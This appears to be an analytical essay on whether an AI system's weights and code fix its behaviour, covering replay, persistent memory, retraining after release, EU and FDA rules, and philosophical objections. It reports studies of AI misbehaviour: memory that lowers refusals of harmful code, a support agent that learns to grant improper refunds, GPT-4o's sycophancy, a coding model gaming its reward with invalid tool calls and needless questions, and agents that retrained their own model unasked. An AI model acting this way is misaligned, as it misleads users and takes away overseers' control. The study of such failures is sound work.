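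*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recording system, calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment" because hosted models change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses stored replies. If the agent sends a tool a request during a replay that it didn't send the first time, the record contains no reply, and the engineers have to decide what the simulated tool should return.

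The disk space example has the same problem. Suppose the backup tool wrongly reported that a copy of the file existed, and the agent deleted the file. A good recording can prove that the tool gave this reply before the deletion. It can also show whether a new safety check would have blocked that deletion. But if the check makes the agent write to the file's owner instead, the recording won't contain the owner's answer, because nobody asked the owner.

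## Does persistent memory turn one model into many different systems?

The agent that was freeing disk space began its task with an empty history. But many current products have persistent memory, meaning they store information in one session and read it in later ones. So when two people ask the same product the same question at the same moment, the model can receive different text for each person.

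### What products store and how the model reads it

Some products keep a list of facts about the user. ChatGPT saves details that users ask it to remember and others that it selects itself. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes a newer version, which continually updates a summary of past chats and, for some users, draws on files and connected email. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation will take the new date into account. The simplest way to give such facts to the model is to copy them into the system prompt.

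Products can also draw on past conversations. ChatGPT has been able to use all of a user's earlier chats since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when they later ask what to have for lunch. ChatGPT searches old chats only when they seem likely to help. Claude searches a user's past chats with a tool call, so the passages it finds enter the context as a tool result.

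Agents may also write notes for themselves. Claude Code reads instruction files that programmers write and a file called MEMORY.md, where it records things like a programmer's corrections. Anthropic says the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever is less, at the start of each session. Longer notes go into separate files, which the model opens when it needs them. All these notes stay on one computer, so a programmer who corrects Claude Code at the office can see the same mistake again on a laptop at home.

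### The same events in a different order

In each of these products, the memory is a state that can change after every exchange. If mₜ stands for its contents at exchange t, then

outputₜ = F(weights, code, promptₜ, R(mₜ, promptₜ))

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, promptₜ, outputₜ)

R selects the stored text that enters the context, and U updates the memory afterwards. Both are part of the code, though the model often does some of the selecting and updating. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a similar formula and points out that memory affects behavior through the text the software retrieves, not by changing the weights.

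Suppose an assistant's memory holds one note per person, and each new note replaces the old one. Two copies of the assistant have the same weights and code and use greedy decoding. Each copy's user tells it the same two facts about a friend, Maria, but the two users give them in opposite orders.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Maria is allergic to nuts | Maria's birthday is May 4 |
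| Second message | Maria's birthday is May 4 | Maria is allergic to nuts |
| Note about Maria afterwards | Birthday May 4 | Allergic to nuts |
| Reply to "What cake should I bake for Maria?" | Almond cake | Lemon cake |

Both copies have received both facts, and both facts are still true. The weights, the code and the question don't determine the reply, even combined with an unordered list of everything the users have said. Adding the contents of the memory does determine it.

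Real systems are less crude, but they also have to select what to keep. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built memories from the same records in the listed order and again in reverse, without changing the text or the dates. One of their methods grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. In one case, a user had described the joy of making a budget plan with friends. When the records were processed in the listed order, the method dropped that record and kept one about the user's later financial activities. Reversing the order preserved the budget record, the only one of the two that supported the right answer to a later question.

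To check that the lost records mattered, Xu and colleagues put them back one at a time. For comparison, they added a different record from the same user instead. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna then answered correctly with the grouping method and with a method that keeps the three latest records.

| What the context contained | Grouping | Three latest |
|---|---|---|
| The supporting record | 87.5% | 94.0% |
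| No supporting record, because of the order | 21.0% | 26.9% |
| The supporting record, put back | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Another record in its place | 28.0% | 16.7% |

Putting the record back also helped the other four models Xu and colleagues tried, although for the smallest, Qwen3-8B, it was not clearly better than adding another record. These figures come from only 33 and 36 questions, and they chose the grouping method because it makes the effect easy to isolate. With A-MEM, a more elaborate system, reordering changed some internal labels but not the text the answering model received.

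Average scores can hide the effect of order. Reversing the order of the three latest records changed overall accuracy by only about 3 points, because some answers got better and others got worse. But the two orders led to different answers far more often than repeated sampling from one prompt did. Task order can also matter for agents that learn from their tasks. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes more of the variation in scores on a set of simulated household tasks to task order (a standard deviation of 1.8) than to random sampling (1.1).

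### What happens as memories build up

Memory can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the summaries in its context. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the summaries and 54.4 percent with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

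Both tests used the same weights. But they compared these summaries with no memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having any programming advice in the context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back to only 66.9 percent.

A single event can also start a habit. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. Its behavior was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety score had dropped sharply, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, so the exact timing is unreliable. A copy whose customer had left a bad rating might have kept following the refund policy.

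A rise in bad behavior over time doesn't prove that memory is the cause, because the work may have become riskier. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with an email agent that worked through the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron as the company neared collapse. The agent accumulated violations, such as leaks of private information, with or without memory.

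They therefore saved copies of an agent's memory at several stages and put the same questions to each copy. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the agent answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. The violation rate still rose as harmless material accumulated. In one example, a memory system had processed two emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

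Many of these test questions had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of events, they found that the accumulated content mattered much more than the order. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, since a rate averaged over many questions can stay steady while individual answers change.

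Memories can affect even unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels and the task was to merge a large product catalog. The researchers checked whether the model would set the tool's validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". Depending on the model, memories like this shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings toward worse values, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories.

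These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When they paired each scenario with memories written for a different one, with no words in common, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4.

People can also deliberately tamper with an agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews such tampering and the defenses against it.

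### Ordinary personalization

Memory is meant to adapt a model's replies to the user, and it is often hard to say when the adaptation goes too far. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and measured how often the models avoided telling users they had done something wrong. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the conversations revealed about the user, increased this rate by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

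The students had talked only to GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models worked from conversations they hadn't taken part in. The students also compared explanations of political topics written with and without their own conversations in the context. About half the time, they judged that one version reflected their views more than the other.

Newer models are also affected. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on cases where a stored memory might reinforce a user's bias, and the median model failed 97 percent of them. A figure that high probably reflects how demanding the cases are more than how the models behave in everyday use. Memory sometimes has too little influence, too. An agent in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) could recall a user's pollen allergy when asked, but ignored it when planning a spring outing.

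The most direct evidence that memory makes copies of one model behave differently comes from a simulated social network. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran 50 agents on a single model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed character description and wrote its own memory. When the researchers gave one agent another's memories, its behavior moved about 60 percent of the way toward the other agent's. Swapping the character descriptions had a slightly smaller effect.

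They also ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions. An agent could build up a very different history each time, but 32 of 37 network-wide measures were stable across runs. It could therefore be possible to predict a good deal about the network as a whole without knowing what any one agent would remember.

### Is memory only a longer prompt?

A defender of the determinacy premise can reply that memory only makes the prompt longer. The stored text reaches the model as tokens, and apart from rounding differences, the same tokens produce the same probabilities wherever they came from. On this view, the 50 agents were one model given 50 different prompts.

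Formally, persistent memory changes a model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that edit their own instructions, illustrates this. If an experimenter clears an agent's memory and restores its original instructions, the next request to the model is byte-for-byte identical to the original one, so memory can't have left any trace in the model. When only the instructions were restored and 50 stored items remained in the context, the replies stayed nearly as far from the original ones as before, though almost any change to a context can alter the wording a good deal.

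Whether a change in memory changes the policy depends on how the policy is defined. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that stores skills while its weights stay frozen, and includes a dialogue with the line "so the LLM doesn't change, but the policy changes because the memory changes?" Suppose the rule for the next action is π(m, h), where m is the memory and h is the history of the current session. Setting m to Ana's memory gives a rule for her sessions, and setting it to Ben's gives another for his. One can describe this as a single policy with two inputs or as a separate policy for each user, and the mathematics is the same. If the history is defined to include any memories from earlier sessions, as it has been so far, the policy doesn't change, but Ana only encounters the part of it that goes with her memory.

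The behavior of a system with persistent memory is not settled at release. The memory is empty then, and its later contents depend on what each user says, what tools return and the model's own earlier replies, so the developer cannot specify them in advance. Ordinary prompts also come after release, but users can see the prompts they type and may not know what their memory contributes. OpenAI warns that the sources listed under a ChatGPT reply may not include everything that shaped it.

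A system's memory also depends on how its software extracts and stores information, not only on what the user typed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems gave in to users' mistaken beliefs more than models that read the raw chat history, and that extracting memories from the chats contributed substantially to the problem. Software faults can also change what is kept, like the 2026 bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning.

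Agents that keep rewriting their notes can perform worse than if they had left the notes alone. In the clearest case in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent got worse at the same problems it had built its memory from. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so small errors accumulated.

If the model and the rule that updates its memory are both deterministic, then the weights, the code and a complete, ordered record of everything users and tools have sent since release determine what the memory contains. But that record, like the memory itself, isn't available at release. A developer can still test the model with a range of sample memories, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and estimate how it will behave with similar ones.

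### Otto's notebook

Whether Ana and Ben are using one system or two depends on where the system ends. Philosophers have had a similar argument about where a person's mind ends. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who walk to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

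Twin Otto is identical to Otto from the skin inward, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs. They write that "if we retain internal structure but change the external features, behaviour may change completely."

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that the notebook is only an input, which is a form of the longer-prompt reply. On that view, Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and then he reads it. They call this explanation "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she had a belief about her memory and then consulted it, and the notebook is as constant a part of Otto's life as memory is of Inga's.

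Others may feel that the real mind is the portable part, the brain that Otto takes into the shower when he leaves his notebook outside. A file of weights is portable in the same way. Clark and Chalmers answer that what matters is whether the information is reliably available when needed. Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep, but nobody says her beliefs vanish. By that standard, a Claude user's ability to turn memory off for a single chat wouldn't put the memory outside the system.

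In Clark and Chalmers's central example, Otto consults his notebook in almost every relevant situation, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically and accepted it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that this earlier acceptance is necessary. Claude Code's MEMORY.md comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since Claude Code writes the file itself and the harness loads the beginning of it every session. Automatic trust is more doubtful, given the agent that recalled a pollen allergy and planned the outing anyway. An archive of old chats that the model searches now and then is a weaker case. The conditions are meant for beliefs, and many people doubt that language models have any, but one can ask whether the memory and the model together govern behavior without settling whether the model has beliefs.

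If the memory is part of the system, Ana and Ben are using two systems with the same weights and code. The systems differ as Otto and Twin Otto do, and they can answer the same question differently. The weights and code are then only part of each system, and the determinacy premise is false for both.

If the memory belongs to the surroundings, there is one system that reads many notebooks. The weights and code may then fix its policy, meaning how it would respond to each possible notebook, but they don't fix what it does for Ana. This answer suits the defender better, but it oddly implies that the customer service agent's habit of giving refunds is not part of the system, even though the agent acquired the habit through its own actions and the company was paying for the refunds. The company could end the habit by deleting the notes, without changing the weights or code.

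## What if the weights change after deployment?

A company can cure an agent of a habit by deleting its notes only if the habit is in the notes. If training has put the habit into the weights, the company has to train the model again or go back to an older file. In most of the cases so far, the weights stayed the same while the behavior varied. But weights can change after release too:

- A provider can replace the model with a newly trained one and keep the name.
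- A provider can retrain the model at regular intervals on data from its users. Each version stays frozen until the next one arrives.
- A system can adjust its own weights while it works.

All of these fit one formula, though a replacement need not draw on users' data:

new weights = A(old weights, data gathered in use)

Take a toy assistant with a single weight, w, that gives a short answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w)) and a long one otherwise. Each night, the update procedure, A, adds 0.1 to w for every thumbs-up that a short answer received that day and subtracts 0.1 for every thumbs-down. Two offices install identical copies with w = 0, so both copies give short answers half the time. In the first office, short answers get eight thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, which raises w to 0.6. In the second, they get three thumbs-up and seven thumbs-down, which lowers w to −0.4. The next morning,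 the first copy gives short answers 65 percent of the time and the second 40 percent.

The data also depend on the old weights, because people can rate only the answers they see. The first office now sees more short answers and will rate more of them, so if tastes there stay the same, the next night's change will probably be larger.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT over the following year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the April 25, 2025 update, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

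OpenAI makes such updates mainly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows each reply's total reward with user approval weighted at one fifth and at two fifths.

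| Share of reward from user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Training with the larger share favors flattery, although neither reply has changed and nobody has asked for it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

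The rollback is good evidence for part of the determinacy premise. OpenAI had kept the old weights, and restoring them brought back the more balanced behavior. But a researcher who tested "GPT-4o" on April 23 and again on April 26 would have tested two sets of weights under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

A new name can show users that a model has been replaced. For example, *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents the software company Cursor's successor to its model Composer 2. Both versions start from the same base model, Kimi K2.5, and differ in their later training. But Cursor has also changed Composer's weights many times between such announcements.

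### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is the company's own model for that agent. Most developers train coding models on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on the work of its customers, an approach they call real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle has five steps:

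1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. One cycle collects interactions amounting to billions of tokens.
2. Software turns these responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and makes the adjustments.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
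5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

A cycle takes about five hours, so at full speed Cursor would produce nearly five new checkpoints a day. If an outside auditor needed two weeks to test one checkpoint, Cursor could replace the weights about 67 times before the audit was finished.

One reason for the hurry is that training works best when the model learning from the data is the one that produced them. If the data come from an older checkpoint, training is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

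Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users of Auto at the same time. Auto is a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margin of error. During the test, two programmers could also have been using different weights under the same name at the same moment, so "Composer 1.5 at noon" may not refer to one set of weights.

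### Two habits that Composer learned from its users

In this kind of training, a model can learn to exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. Jackson and colleagues give two examples.

In the first case, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a difficult task one time in five. A genuine attempt scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call gets no score. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at that task less likely and invalid calls more likely.

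Cursor fixed this by counting a broken call as a bad result. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would again be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the behavior.

The second habit was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user to clarify the request instead of writing code. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became the worse choice, however often Composer did it. Cursor was monitoring how often Composer edited code, saw the rate falling, and changed the reward function to stabilize it.

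Both habits came from the weights Cursor first released combined with a reward function, a rule for discarding data and the reactions of a great many programmers, so those weights alone did not determine them. Cursor also could not easily have predicted the result. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of a coding agent's environment to simulate, and that this is their main reason for training on real users.

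They also argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people who need working code will complain when a model cheats, while in a simulation the model gets a higher score. Cursor saw such cheating while training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, when the model recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, though monitoring tools caught this and similar cases.

The argument works well for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less well for conversation. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model, provided that the reward captures what users want. In the GPT-4o trial, people seemed to like the new version, so their immediate reactions would not have exposed the problem.

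### Learning while reading

Composer's weights stay the same while it answers a request, but test-time training changes some of a model's weights as it processes text. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies a method called TTT-E2E, in which the model processes text in chunks. After each chunk, it measures how well it predicted the chunk's tokens and adjusts certain weights in the last quarter of its layers to improve the prediction. Its attention covers only a limited stretch of recent text, but what it learned from a chunk can stay in the weights after the chunk is outside that stretch.

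Whether weight changes after deployment affect the determinacy premise depends on how long they last. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which the model updates for the text it is processing, from slow weights, which stay fixed and determine how the model updates the fast ones.

Some released models already contain something similar. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models keep a matrix of numbers that they update as they read. The basic update, called the delta rule, compares what the matrix currently returns for a given cue with what it ought to return, and corrects part of the difference. With a single number s in place of the matrix, the rule is

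new s = s + β × (v − s)

Here v is the value to be stored and β sets the size of the correction. If s is 0.5, v is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the new s is 0.7. The Qwen models use a "gated" version, which also lets old contents fade.

One could call s a weight, because the model multiplies by it, or part of the context, because it records what the model has read. Either name fits the mathematics. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* cites proofs that one type of test-time training is equivalent to a form of attention, a mechanism ordinary models also use. If the fast weights start from the same values for every new text, the slow weights and the text read so far determine them, apart from rounding. The premise that weights and code fix behavior then applies just as it does to an ordinary model with a prompt.

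If the weight changes carry over from one session to the next, the system's later behavior depends on everything it has learned from, which may include its own output. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* describes a loop in which the current weights generate a chunk of text, the model learns from it, and the altered weights generate the next chunk. As the title indicates, this loop can make the model unstable. It also means that a randomly drawn token, which in a model with fixed weights affects the rest of one conversation, can change the weights used in later ones.

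### Research and products in late 2026

Researchers are working on many ways to make such learning last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts 87 papers on updating weights during deployment. In some, the model has a periodic "sleep" phase that moves what it has learned in its context into its weights. Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes a method called TTRL, in which a model answers questions that have no answer key and its rewards are derived from its own answers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) proposes extracting general lessons from customers' use of a model and training them into its weights.

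*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does household tasks by "day" and decides by "night" whether to edit its own weights. It can also test whether an edit helps. The experiment compared four sizes of one model family. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, completed only 7.8 percent of its first tasks and made no edit. The version with 9 billion weights wrote and ran 154 programs in one night without requesting a test of its edit. A final check put the edit's effect at −0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the agent withdrew it. Only the largest, with 27 billion weights, found an edit that its own tests and the final check clearly supported. The experiment covered one model family and one kind of task, so it can't establish the size at which other models could do the same.

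Products have moved more slowly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of frontier models, the most capable available, are frozen once the models are deployed. Telling such a model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, although a thumbs-up may help train the next version, as the GPT-4o update shows. The article describes the freeze as partly a safeguard, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

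*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) adds two practical reasons. Retraining a large model after every session is far too expensive, and training it on a few recent conversations tends to damage its general abilities. Companies also can't simply switch on test-time training in an existing model, because a model isn't prepared for such updates unless its original training included them. Many agents therefore learn by revising their notes and instructions while their weights stay the same.

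Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that this division will last for some time. Changes to memory and instructions are already reaching products because they are fairly cheap and easy to inspect and reverse. Before companies let a model's weights change routinely, they need ways to protect privacy, detect poisoned data, check for lost abilities and undo a bad update. Cursor's tests before each release meet some of these needs.

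Weights can also change without the provider deciding to change them. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported controlled experiments in which agents doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model they ran on, although nobody had told them to.

### The premise with a date attached

The determinacy premise doesn't mention time, and once the weights can change, it has two readings. On the first, the weights and code in use at a given moment fix the system's behavior at that moment. With Wₜ for the weights at time t, the earlier formula for hosted models becomes

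outputₜ = F(Wₜ, codeₜ, contextₜ, further arguments)

Retraining does not undermine this reading. Each Composer checkpoint is a fixed file, so whether the reading holds for it depends on the seed, the batch and the other arguments already discussed, just as it does for a model that never changes.

On the second reading, the system released in March has a fixed behavior from then on. Write W₀ for the March weights and D₀, D₁ and D₂ for the data from the first three rounds of use. After three updates, the weights are

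W₃ = A(A(A(W₀, D₀), D₁), D₂)

In March, when only W₀ exists, two companies could release identical assistants with identical update procedures. If the first company's customers reward clarifying questions and the second's punish them, the two assistants may respond differently to the same request by June. The March weights and code would not have determined the June response, so the second reading is false for any system that learns from its users in a way that affects its replies.

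A defender could say that the June model is a different system, and that the March model still has its fixed behavior even though the company has withdrawn it. This view is consistent and fits the GPT-4o case well, since OpenAI was able to bring the earlier version back. But it implies that a programmer who has used Composer for a month may have used more than a hundred systems without choosing to switch. A claim about what "Composer" will do would then hold for only hours, which is hardly what people mean when they say that a product's behavior is already settled.

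If A counts as part of the code, the toy assistant's March release fixes how it will learn, because its nightly rule never changes. In the real cases, people were part of the procedure, and the code that existed in March did not contain their decisions. Cursor's engineers rewrote the reward rules after seeing what Composer had learned. OpenAI's managers weighed favorable test results against the doubts of a few testers and chose to release the update.

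An old test still has some value after the weights change. If each update is small, a result from March is good evidence about behavior in April. The A/B figures for Composer suggest modest changes, at least in the behaviors that Cursor measured. But small changes can add up over hundreds of updates, and a single update to GPT-4o changed its behavior enough for users to notice within days.

### How the law treats systems that change

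Regulators have had to decide whether an approval still applies after a system has changed. The European Union's AI Act anticipates such changes in *Article 3*, whose definition of an AI system covers those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's *Recital 12* explains that adaptiveness refers to self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* notes that official guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, so a system with frozen weights can also fall under the Act.

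The stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before releasing one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 says that the law should then treat the modified system as a new AI system, much as the defender of the premise proposed.

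The AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after deployment. Changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. A system that meets these conditions can keep its approval while its weights change.

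Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change its accuracy for different demographic groups. In another version, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether either change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore choose between a narrow assessment, which they may soon have to repeat, and a broad one that leaves room for later changes. In a third version, the retailer only adjusts the scoring and lowers the cutoff for its shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

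These duties are not yet in force because an amendment to the Act postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. The rules on substantial modification also fit general-purpose chatbots poorly because, as Schnurr points out, these products usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with.

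In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A chatbot with frozen weights that samples its replies meets only the second condition, because it can give different replies to the same input.

The FDA can also authorize a predetermined change control plan, a power Congress wrote into law at the end of 2022. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan for software that detects tumors in scans might allow retraining every three months, as long as each new version finds at least 92 percent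 of the tumors in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA would then have approved a procedure and a minimum standard that allow many different sets of weights.

A change control plan covers one device, but a change to that device can affect others. Schnurr imagines a European hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk from an operation. After the operation, a second system watches the patient's vital signs and raises an alarm sooner if the first system rated the patient as high-risk. The first system's maker retrains it on newer data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system's maker tested it with the old risk ratings, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed its weights or code.

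## Can the claim be saved by counting everything else as input?

In the hospital example, the second system's alarms changed because another system sent it different risk ratings. Someone who thinks that behavior is fixed has a simple answer: the rating is an input, and a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The same answer works for every case so far. Written out in full, it is

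output = F(weights, code, prompt, seed, chip and kernels, batch, hardware faults, tool results, actions of others, memory, later changes to the weights)

This is a serious defense. A calculator's square root key has fixed behavior even though its answer depends on the number typed. The formula also claims that the list is complete, which could be false. If two runs matched on all eleven items and still produced different text, the list would be missing something.

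Engineers test that claim whenever they replay a run, and the replay often matches the original. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way to check a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) for a customer. The company keeps sealed records, and an auditor uses them to repeat selected training steps. With models of 7 to 14 billion weights and deterministic arithmetic, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals to the last bit. So even a change to the weights can be determined by inputs that people can record.

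### The objection that everything is a function of something

This defense may make the claim trivially true. Bertrand Russell described the problem in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912, reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*). He argued that a particle, however it moves, is in one place at each moment, so some function gives its position at every time. If formulas can be as complicated as we like, every system of this kind is deterministic, and calling it deterministic conveys no information.

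A chatbot's log is a function in this trivial sense. Suppose it shows the reply "Queens" at 12:01 and "New York City" at 12:02. Each time is paired with exactly one reply, and that would be true even if someone had chosen every reply by rolling a die.

Russell partly remedied this by requiring that laws not mention the time itself. That excludes the log, but not a function of the complete state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains why determinists usually start from the whole world instead of a part of it. Suppose Mary sees Sirius one night and decides to stay outside longer. A month earlier, the starlight that would reach her eye was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system then didn't settle what she would do. To settle it a month ahead, one would need the state of everything within a light-month of her.

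A data center is in Mary's position. Its complete state at noon doesn't settle what it will answer at five past, because a question that someone in Lisbon is about to type hasn't arrived. To fix that question in advance, the list of inputs would have to include the person in Lisbon, whatever they are about to read in the news, and so on outward. If physics is deterministic, a long enough list will work. But then this formula is true as well:

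output = F(mass of a pebble in Lisbon, complete state of the world)

Nobody would conclude that the pebble fixes what the chatbot writes. Once the list includes the whole world, we learn no more about the weights from putting "weights and code" first than we learn about the pebble from this formula.

### How far the list can grow

The defender's eleven inputs are far less than the complete state of the world, and adding some of them is harmless. The inputs differ in when their values come into existence and who sets them.

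| Added input | When its value exists | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Before the reply | The operator, if they choose to |
| Chip and kernels | Before the reply | The operator |
| Batch | During the reply | Other users' requests, unless the operator fixes its shape |
| Hardware faults | Before or during the reply | The physical condition of the chip |
| Memory | Before the reply but after release | Users, tools and the model's own output |
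| Tool results and actions of others | During the task | The outside world |
| Later changes to the weights | After release | The developer and, often, users' data |

Counting the seed as input barely weakens the claim, because an operator can choose the seed in advance. If a tester checks what the model writes with seed 1, a customer can rely on that result later.

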